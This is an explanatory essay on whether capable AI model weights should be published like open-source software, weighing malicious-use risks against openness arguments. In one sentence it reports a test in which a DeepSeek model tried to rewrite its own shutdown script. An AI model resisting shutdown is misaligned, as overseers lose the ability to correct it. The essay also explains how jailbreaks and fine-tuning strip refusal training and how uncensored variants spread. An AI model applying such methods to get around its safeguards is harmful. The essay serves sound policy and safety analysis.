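# Releasing AI like ordinary software: the malicious-use argument and the open-source reply

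## What it means to release an AI model, and the argument in outline

Releasing an AI model means giving people outside the organisation that built it a way to use it. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and offer access through a website or a paid service, or it can publish the model as a file that anyone may download. Programmers have shared ordinary software as free downloads for decades, and many of them think AI should be shared the same way. Their critics fear that terrorists, criminals and hostile states will gain the means of catastrophic attack once a capable enough model is public, and that nobody will be able to take the model back.

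### What the file contains

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program converts text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights start out more or less random, and during training a computer adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights. It had been trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, but it could also summarise, translate and answer simple questions at a rudimentary level.

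Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the product of its training without paying for it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying one costs almost nothing. The weights of DeepSeek v3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, take up about 1.3 terabytes (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025), so they fit on many external hard drives.

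Running a large model is harder than copying it, because the weights have to fit into the memory of specialised chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at the original two bytes per weight, or 405 gigabytes when compressed to one byte. A single Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum for the compressed version at eight chips, or $200,000, before servers and electricity. Most individuals can't afford that, but a company, a university or an organised criminal group easily can, and any of these can also rent the chips by the hour. Smaller models need much less hardware: a version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer.

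### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

A customer of a closed model sends a request to computers that the developer or a partner controls, and gets an answer back. Many of the safeguards operate on those computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several things this control lets the developer do, including watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, ban users, fix a safeguard after someone finds a flaw in it, and withdraw the model.

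None of this applies to a person who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights are public. The model runs on that person's own machine or a rented one, and the developer can't see the inputs or outputs. Both a hospital with confidential records and a fraudster may want this privacy. The downloader pays only for computing and can keep using the same version even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind.

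A downloader can also alter the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. The same process can undo the training that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but the work happens on their machines and under their rules. Finally, a downloader can examine the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require, and can pass the file on to anyone.

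### The steps between closed and open

There are several options between keeping a model secret and making it fully public. Solaiman (2023) looked at five years of releases and distinguished six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven levels. The table combines the two scales.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
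|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Vetted partners | Test or use the model under an agreement | Choose the partners and set the terms | Larger versions of GPT-2, May 2019 |
| Hosted application | Type requests and look at the results | Monitor, filter, ban, update, withdraw | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Build the model into other software; sometimes fine-tune it | Monitor, filter, ban, update, withdraw | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
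| Download of the weights | Run, alter, copy and redistribute the model | Set licence terms; offer newer versions | Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Full publication | All of that, and study or rebuild the model from its data and code | Offer newer versions | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

For malicious use, the developer loses the most control when it lets people download the weights, because it can stop selling access through a programming interface at any time but can't recall weights it has published. As Solaiman pointed out, vetting the people who download does not help much, because any of them can send the file to somebody else. A leak can also turn a restricted release into an open one. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, and the weights leaked twelve days later. Theft would have the same effect, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly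 confirmed case as of December 2025.

People often use "open-source" for any model whose weights can be downloaded. Strictly, an open-source model comes with the code and data information needed to study and rebuild it, under a licence that leaves people free to use it as they wish. Meta's Llama models meet neither condition, so "open-weight" describes them better. The difference matters more to a scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does than to somebody planning a fraud, who needs a working model and has little use for its training data.

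### How release practice changed

OpenAI first withheld GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of malicious use and published a version less than a tenth of its size. It then released larger versions in stages while partners studied the risks. EFF, an American digital-rights group, criticised the company for hinting at dangers without giving evidence. Nine months after the announcement, OpenAI published the whole model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then it knew of five other groups that had reproduced the model, according to *The Batch*'s *How to Share Dangerous AI*. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. Within weeks, CyberScoop reported, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published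 by Senator Josh Hawley's office, includes a letter in which the two American senators complained that LLaMA would write a letter from someone pretending to be the recipient's son and begging for money, a request that OpenAI's ChatGPT refused. They also granted that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field.

Meta published later Llama models for general download, but the strongest models stayed closed. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, whose weights anyone could download and which matched o1, a leading OpenAI model, on a number of tests. That August, OpenAI published open weights for the first time since GPT-2. By September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, as Hedlin (2026) observed in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and they trailed the best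 closed models by months. China's policy is less settled than these releases suggest. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed to a July speech in which Xi Jinping encouraged open source and, in his next point, called for security and control. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires a separate approval before it releases the weights of a model that has passed review for its own online service. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with the leading closed ones.

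### Malicious use and catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as lost jobs. The warning against open release is mainly about malicious use, in which a person uses AI to cause harm intentionally. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose by mistake has malfunctioned. AI that acts on its own, against the wishes of the people running it, is a different problem. In a recent test, the research organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters, and 12% of the time with them. Open release affects this risk too, because the provider's filters are not released with the model. But reducing malfunctions can increase the risk of malicious use, because a model that makes fewer mistakes and follows instructions more faithfully is safer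 for honest users but also more useful to attackers.

People on all sides of the debate use "catastrophic" loosely. Here it means an attack that does harm on the scale of a whole population, either by killing very large numbers of people, as a deliberately started epidemic could, or by disabling power, water or hospitals across a country for long enough that many people die. Fraud, blackmail, harassment and fake sexual images are serious and already common, and they can ruin victims' lives. But each incident is limited in scale, and victims, police and companies can respond while the harm continues. The harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 (misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing) were all of this limited kind. Cyberattacks can be of either kind, ranging from the theft of one person's password to the failure of a power grid.

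When the possible harms of a release are bounded, it makes sense to weigh the typical user against the typical abuser, publish the model, see what happens and adjust. When the possible harm is catastrophic, the typical user hardly matters, because even if a million people use the model well, the outcome can still depend on whether a single group has both the intention and the competence to cause a catastrophe. There would then be no second chance to choose a different release policy.

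### The warning in five claims

Few people who warn about malicious use want every model kept closed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the Centre for the Governance of AI as saying that open release has done more good than harm for most software and most AI so far, and as objecting only for some highly capable models. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* likewise credits open weights with greater transparency, wider testing and a less concentrated market. On the other side, CSET quotes Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought that a few proprietary systems controlling what everyone reads would be considerably more dangerous than any imagined catastrophe from open ones. The outline below gives the case for restraint with models near the frontier, meaning the most capable at a given date, and the usual open-source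 reply to each claim.

1. AI differs from ordinary software in ways that matter, because one general-purpose model can help with an enormous range of tasks, including tasks its developer never had in mind. *Reply:* encryption programs and tools for probing networks also serve whoever runs them, and publishing such tools has helped defenders at least as much as attackers.

2. Publication cannot be undone, and a downloader can remove the safeguards. *Reply:* closed models leak harmful help too, since skilled attackers in tests still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in its second update.

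3. The abilities in question, above all in biology and in hacking, enable mass harm. *Reply:* a model adds little to what books, search engines and skilled accomplices already provide, and the practical difficulties of a large attack remain.

4. These abilities spread fast, and one release is enough, because a single published file can serve every malicious user who has the means to run it. *Reply:* if abilities spread so fast, one developer's restraint achieves little, because others will soon build and publish something equivalent.

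5. Developers should therefore hold back the weights of models with such abilities, and governments should make them do so if necessary. *Reply:* restriction would leave a powerful technology in the hands of a few companies and states, and deprive independent researchers and defenders of the models they need.

Restraint would be justified if a model had a dangerous ability, nobody could withdraw the model after release, and people without it could not get much the same help elsewhere. Permanence alone is not enough. GPT-2's release was permanent, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune it to write propaganda, but the model had no ability that came close to causing mass harm.

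Rapid spread is a problem for both camps because it makes a single careless release more dangerous and shortens the time a careful developer gains by waiting. AISI's researchers treat the interval between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, so a delay of a few months has almost no value unless organisations use it to repair their systems. A developer exercising restraint might withhold the weights until defenders have had access for half a year, publish a smaller model and sell access to the larger one, or never publish at all. Evidence that justifies a delay may be far too weak to justify a permanent ban.

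## Whether AI should be treated like other software

Open-source software is the main precedent for publishing AI models. Programmers release its source code, the human-readable text of a program, for anyone to read, change and pass on, and much of the world's computing now depends on it. GitHub (2024), which runs a website where more than 100 million programmers share code, described this precedent when the US Commerce Department asked for views on models with public weights. It cited surveys in which 96% of software contained open-source components and 99% of the 500 largest American companies used some. It also cited a study that estimated open-source software's value to its users at $8.8 trillion. GitHub argued that AI models, like other software, are general-purpose tools whose dangers come from particular applications, and that the evidence of added risk did not justify government restrictions.

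The industry returned to the comparison in July 2026, when US policymakers were debating limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the programmers who rejected the idea in the 1980s that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. About 25 companies and organisations signed it at first. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI.

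### The security argument for openness

Many programmers hold that open code is safer because more people look at it and notice flaws sooner. Dries Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, describes how repairs work at Drupal, the open-source website software he founded. When someone privately reports a flaw, the security team keeps it quiet while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. Security specialists dismiss the alternative, hiding the code and hoping that attackers will not find its weaknesses, as "security through obscurity". Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, summarise the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that openness tends to work better in this field because software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them. GitHub adds that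 spy agencies find it harder to hoard secret flaws when independent researchers keep finding the same ones.

The July letter makes the same claim for AI. According to *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the letter argues that more researchers would audit open models and patch their weaknesses, whereas a handful of closed models would be "single points of failure".

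GitHub's usage figures show that open-source software is useful and that companies trust it, but they don't establish that it is secure, because a program can have millions of users and very few people checking it. OpenSSL, the open-source encryption library behind much of the web, contained a serious flaw known as Heartbleed for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Programmers then had a fix ready almost immediately, and this ability to repair flaws quickly is the stronger part of the argument for open source.

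### The encryption precedent

In the 1990s the US government regulated strong encryption software as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free email encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years under the arms-export laws and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after learning that he would need an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge and then an appeals panel held that source code was speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in early 2000, before the rehearing.

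In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan treat this episode as a warning. The government had feared that encryption would let criminals communicate beyond the reach of the police, and had also proposed compulsory back doors. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. They tell a similar story about a 1995 bill, introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a much narrower version that applied to people who knowingly aided a crime.

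The encryption precedent is a good reason to distrust official predictions of harm, especially when the benefits are still hard to see. It is less relevant to a model that can help design a pathogen. Encryption mainly protects people. A bank that encrypts its customers' data is safer even if every thief also has encryption. Knowing how to make a virus more contagious doesn't give anyone comparable protection against a person who has made one. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that the historical evidence is mixed, since the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite led Americans to accept wider surveillance powers.

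### Resilience and non-proliferation

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the fullest statement of the software view. They use "normal" to mean that societies can manage AI with the kinds of institutions and policies that have worked for earlier inventions. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

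Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two strategies. Non-proliferation limits who can get powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls or a ban on open weights. Resilience prepares society to withstand harm from any source, with early-warning systems, well-defended infrastructure, and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws. They prefer resilience, partly because they think non-proliferation would fail: the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, the cost of training keeps falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. They also think non-proliferation is fragile. If safety depends on keeping a few models secret, one leak can defeat it, and if thousands of products depend on the same model, one weakness affects them all. They compare this to the worms of the 2000s that spread through Microsoft Windows because so many computers ran it.

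Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI. They describe a "hands-off" policy, with no government restrictions on AI developers or their models, as "treating AI like just another computer application". They reject it because the spread of "capable AI hackers and virologists" would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and because nobody can recall published weights. They think no one should publish a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

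This criticism applies more to the hands-off policy than to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want government to fund defences, require transparency from developers and collect reports of incidents. They disagree more sharply with Hendrycks and colleagues over the nuclear comparison behind the latter's strategy. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nuclear non-proliferation was enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas AI has no such bottleneck and rival states can match the best models within months. That is a serious objection to permanent controls, but it is also a reason for caution when deciding whether to publish a particular model. If no physical obstacle stops people from using a model once they have the file, the last good opportunity to limit access comes before the developer publishes it.

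Resilience also has to be built before it can protect anyone. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI may upset the balance between cyber attackers and defenders, as the early internet did when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They also concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. The two strategies are therefore less opposed than their names suggest, since a short restriction can be part of building resilience.

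Some critics reject the word "normal". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a profound jump in capabilities and disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if anyone built one. The danger of malicious use doesn't depend on how quickly AI spreads through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for them.

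### How far the comparison holds

A programmer can follow what a web server does by reading its source code line by line, but can't read a model's weights this way. GitHub compared weights to a compiled software library, which is code already translated into a form that machines can run. The comparison is apt, but it weakens GitHub's case, because the benefit of having many people inspect software comes from source code, not compiled files. GitHub also acknowledged that researchers could not yet explain how large models produce specific outputs. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". Anyone can notice the overuse, but outsiders can only guess that formal Nigerian English in the training data is responsible.

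Open-source projects also depend on users being able to contribute improvements to the original project, or to start an independent version if they dislike where it is going. Nobel and colleagues argue that public weights support neither properly, because a thorough repair or a real change of direction requires the training data. They compare working without it to deducing a cake's recipe from the finished cake. This is somewhat too strict, since outsiders have found ways to run open models on less expensive hardware and adapt them to new tasks. Far more people can also test an open model's behaviour than a company has on staff. Still, open weights help people find a model's faults more than they help them correct the causes.

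Software companies can send a patch to most users automatically, though the process is far from perfect, and Hendrycks and colleagues stress the long delays before operators of critical infrastructure install patches. But the owner of a vulnerable server wants the patch, because the flaw puts the owner at risk. A terrorist with a model that gives useful advice on pathogens has every reason to keep the unpatched version. GitHub accepted that a developer cannot fully recall a released model and suggested a procedure for notifying users instead. A notice would help a hospital that had built a product on a faulty model, but it would not stop the terrorist from using the model.

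When a developer repairs a flaw in a web browser, the browser still does everything its users want, but the dangerous abilities of an AI model are often the same ones that make it valuable. A model that understands how viruses infect cells is useful for making vaccines, and a model that can find flaws in software can help people repair them. The right comparison is therefore with software built to do something risky, such as a fuzzer, which bombards a program with malformed inputs to see what makes it crash. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers have outperformed humans at finding flaws for years and that anyone can download them. Fuzzers became standard defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. This is a strong precedent for publishing AI that finds software flaws, but a weak one for publishing AI with dangerous biological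 abilities, because defenders cannot patch human bodies as they patch programs.

Computers, operating systems and programming languages are also general-purpose tools, and few people would restrict them because criminals use them. A capable model differs from these tools because it can supply some of the skill its user lacks, whereas a programming language is no use to someone who can't program. GitHub thought in 2024 that malicious use depended partly on how many people could build applications around a model, and that a shortage of machine-learning experts kept that number down. This protection weakens as models become easier to run and better at writing their own supporting software. But generality also makes regulation more disruptive, because restricting a model affects all its uses at once. Buytaert once wanted a software regulator modelled on the US drug agency, which approves medicines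 for particular purposes. He now thinks car regulation is a better example, because the law deals separately with the manufacturer, the driver and the bar that serves the driver too much alcohol.

The victims of malicious AI use usually had no part in choosing the model, whereas a company that installs an insecure program takes much of the risk itself and can choose a safer product. Open-source licences also disclaim liability, which GitHub defends as necessary for free sharing. Buytaert would hold each party responsible for the decisions it controls: the developer for testing and release, the product builder for what the system can access, and the user for deliberate misuse. This seems fair for fraud, where a court can punish the fraudster and perhaps compensate the victim. But assigning responsibility after an attack that kills much of a city's population is a poor substitute for preventing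 the attack.

### When publication helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a more systematic way to make these comparisons. They noticed that both sides in the dispute over GPT-2 were borrowing from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the term for warning a software maker about a flaw before announcing it publicly. Two master's students at Brown University, who had reproduced GPT-2 and published their version, objected that such delays often last only about a month in software. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether lessons about software flaws apply to AI research at all.

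Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication increases attackers' ability to do harm with how much it increases defenders' ability to prevent it. The attackers' gain depends partly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from each other, and partly on whether they can use it. Those who benefit most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A published AI model is especially valuable to a group that can afford to run one but not to train one.

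The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more: whether publication will lead more people to work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. Publication is good for security when it increases protection more than it increases the ability to do harm, and misjudging this matters more when the possible harm is larger.

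The last two questions explain most of the difference between fields. The table gives Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, as things stood when they wrote.

| What someone publishes | Is there an effective defence? | How does it reach those at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually, often within weeks | Automatic updates; on websites, immediately |
| A way to copy a building's master key | Only replacing the master-key system | Someone must change the locks building by building |
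| A method for making a dangerous virus | Not always; HIV still has no vaccine | It cannot, where no defence exists |
| A design for enriching uranium | No adequate defence against the bomb | A centrifuge design does not help anyone build a shelter |
| A program that imitates voices | Partial; software may detect some fakes | Phone companies would have to monitor calls, or people stop trusting voices |

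In the last case, a real crime, thieves used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. People ordinarily recognise each other by voice, and no company can send the public an update that replaces this useful habit. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI would often exploit social habits like this one. Automatic detection also has limits. The team behind Grover, a model that could both write and detect fake news articles, found that after the detector filtered Grover's articles, the remaining ones were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not count the economic and scientific benefits of publication.

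They also rejected the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, since otherwise every group can justify publishing by pointing to the others. That is good advice for a community that can agree on rules, but it is less help to a developer whose competitors have already decided to publish.

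The model gives different results for the two abilities that matter most here. AI that finds software flaws belongs largely in the first row of the table, because defenders can repair the flaws they find, although their advantage is weaker at hospitals and power companies with old equipment. AI that helps create pathogens belongs nearer the third row. Even there, defenders have options besides a vaccine. Kapoor and Narayanan want to make attacks harder to prepare, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. If the screening worked well, publishing an AI model would add much less danger than the table implies. But while the screening has gaps, the developer can't count on it when deciding whether to publish.

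### The argument from context

Another argument against restricting models is that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on facts outside the conversation. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also block honest marketing.

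They also argue that a propagandist can spread disinformation without false content, by asking a model for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context later. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy that found true but misleading information had about 50 times the effect of false information on social media. Similarly, they argue that someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about general laboratory work, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

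Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that the main defences belong at the point of attack. Email filters, lists of malicious websites and better-protected operating systems stop phishing whether a human or a machine wrote the message. If so, the difference in risk between open and closed release may be small. They recommend measuring it separately for each kind of harm.

This argument is mostly convincing for everyday crime, but it also points to an advantage of closed models. When the danger of a request depends on context, a company that runs a model can look back over hundreds of requests from one account and see a pattern that no single request reveals. The developer of a downloaded model cannot see those requests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this advantage and add that the risk of a ban or prosecution might deter some people.

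### Control at the source

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use the model, and that choosing between them takes judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions, agreeing that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children because such material is harmful however people use it.

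A model asked for a sexual image of an adult has no way to determine whether that person has consented, so it can avoid making abusive images only by refusing to make any nude images. Narayanan and Kapoor call this blanket refusal a worthwhile trade-off, because society loses much less without AI-generated nudes than without AI-written emails. Yet by the logic of the phishing example, the model's inability to determine consent should be a reason to leave it alone. Once they accept the trade-off, the question becomes whether the harm prevented is worth the legitimate uses lost, since harm nearly always depends on context.

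Advanced virology is a strong candidate for control on those terms. Billions of people write emails, but few need detailed help making a virus spread more easily, and most of those who do work in laboratories that a developer could identify. A company could withhold this ability from the public and still offer it to approved researchers. Honest users would lose little, while a single misuse might kill a very large number of people. But Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about excessive refusal applies fully to general biology, because many more students and scientists depend on it.

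*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which adjusts a model's behaviour to people's preferences and to context, from capability control, which sets hard limits that should hold even when somebody tries to get around them. Developers can impose such limits by choosing the training data, by changing the weights or the model's internal workings, or by filtering the finished system's inputs and outputs. The paper recommends using all three, since each fails in different ways. An open-weight model can be run without the developer's filters, which leaves only the first two methods. Neither is simple, because the same knowledge often has good and bad uses, and a model that has never seen a dangerous procedure may still work it out by combining harmless pieces of information.

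People also disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it demands such control. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to calculate from and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They are right about the false precision of these estimates, but an unknown probability could still be high, and a developer that publishes a model is also acting on a guess about it.

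Buytaert, who strongly supports open weights, argues that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similarly widespread harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country. He thinks the best argument for ever blocking a release is that it cannot be undone. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed the threshold, but he believed one eventually would.

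## What control a developer loses when the weights are published

Suppose someone asks a model to write ransomware, a program that scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. The outcome depends largely on whose computer the model runs on.

### The request on a hosted model

Someone making a dangerous request on the developer's own service needs an account, and the developer may have checked a name or a payment card before opening it. An input filter, typically a smaller AI model used only to recognise dangerous requests, can block the request before the main model processes it. If the request gets through, the main model will probably refuse, because developers train their models to turn down such requests. Some people get round that training with a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak, but an output filter then checks the answer and can still withhold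 it.

The developer can also keep a record of the exchange. Staff or automated monitors may later notice that the same account has been asking about hospital networks, and ban it. If the person used a new trick, the developer can adjust the filters or retrain the model to protect against anyone who tries it later.

As a last resort, a developer can withdraw a model whose weights it hasn't published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall the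 copies.

### The same request on a downloaded copy

When a person types the same request into a downloaded copy, it goes straight to the model. Only the model's own training can still block it, and the person may have picked a copy that no longer refuses.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | What happens to it after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | The developer's sign-up system | Disappears, because nobody needs an account to run a file |
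| Input and output filters | Separate programs around the model | Becomes optional, because whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Logging and monitoring | The developer's servers | Disappears, because the requests never reach the developer |
| Trained refusal | The weights | Survives in the original file, but a downloader can remove it |
| Later patches | The developer's servers | Reaches only those who choose to download the new version |
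| Withdrawal | The developer's servers | Slows new downloads but leaves existing copies working |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | The weights | Survives, and takes more effort to undo than refusal does |

Some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, publish filters alongside their open-weight models. AISI considers the filters useful even though anyone can switch them off, because they prevent accidents, stop some unsophisticated misuse and save work for companies that build products on the models.

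According to Bengio and colleagues, removing a model from Hugging Face or GitHub, the main places to download one, is also a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but motivated people can still find a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, which users had used to make pornography without those people's consent. Users organised to save the models before they disappeared, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they uploaded them to Hugging Face.

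### Uncensored variants

Trained refusal is fragile because it usually leaves the underlying ability in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes safety training as often no more than a "wrapper" around what a model can already do. A model that refuses to write ransomware can still program well. Somebody who removes the refusal doesn't have to teach the model anything, so the job is quick and cheap, as AISI describes it.

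Most malicious users don't even have to do this themselves, because one person can alter a model and upload the result for everybody. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had stripped out their safeguards, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), identified over 11,000 by tracing which models people had derived from which others and what data they had used. It also cites research showing that cybercriminals increasingly run their services on such models. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, hundreds of uncensored variants appeared, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

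These counts are a poor measure of harm. Many of the files are probably compressed or merged versions of one another, and a tag records how someone modified a model, which may have little to do with how people use it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". But the counts show that a developer can't rely on refusal training to protect the public after release. GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests by Anthropic once its restrictions were removed.

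Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It also requires uploaders to minimise the risk that people will use their files to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can remove files and suspend accounts. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an outside record of the rules, dates them to April 2025 and records no change by October 2026. It also notes that a clause letting the company moderate further kinds of content as machine learning advances doesn't define the criteria or the process.

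The ban on hacking tools depends on what a model was designed for, and an uncensored general-purpose model wasn't designed for any particular use. Early in October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found others on the site with similar advertising, and the company did not answer questions about the difference in treatment. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, conceded that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but thought that distributing the results to everyone was a separate problem. That seems right for casual misusers, but a well-organised group would lose very little if the platform removed every such file.

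### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge intact, a more durable safeguard would be to keep the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried this with biology. As a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, it used topics in virology and genetics that are fairly harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous ones.

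They began by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on these topics. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of them to cause concern and were kept. In the stricter version, the researchers threw out all the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

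O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on everything. The standard multiple-choice test was so badly constructed that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version of the test in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

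More importantly, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the knowledge would stay out. They trained the filtered models further on the missing subject, as an attacker might, using about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of scientific text. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, each one a round of adjustments to the weights. Defences that developers add after training had failed at least ten times sooner. Those defences also failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same fine-tuning. An honest company that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore destroy its safeguards accidentally.

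Filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when a question came with the summary of a paper containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model, so the added danger may be small. But Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and models trained in a subject may likewise be better at it than models without that training. Nobody has tested this properly on large models.

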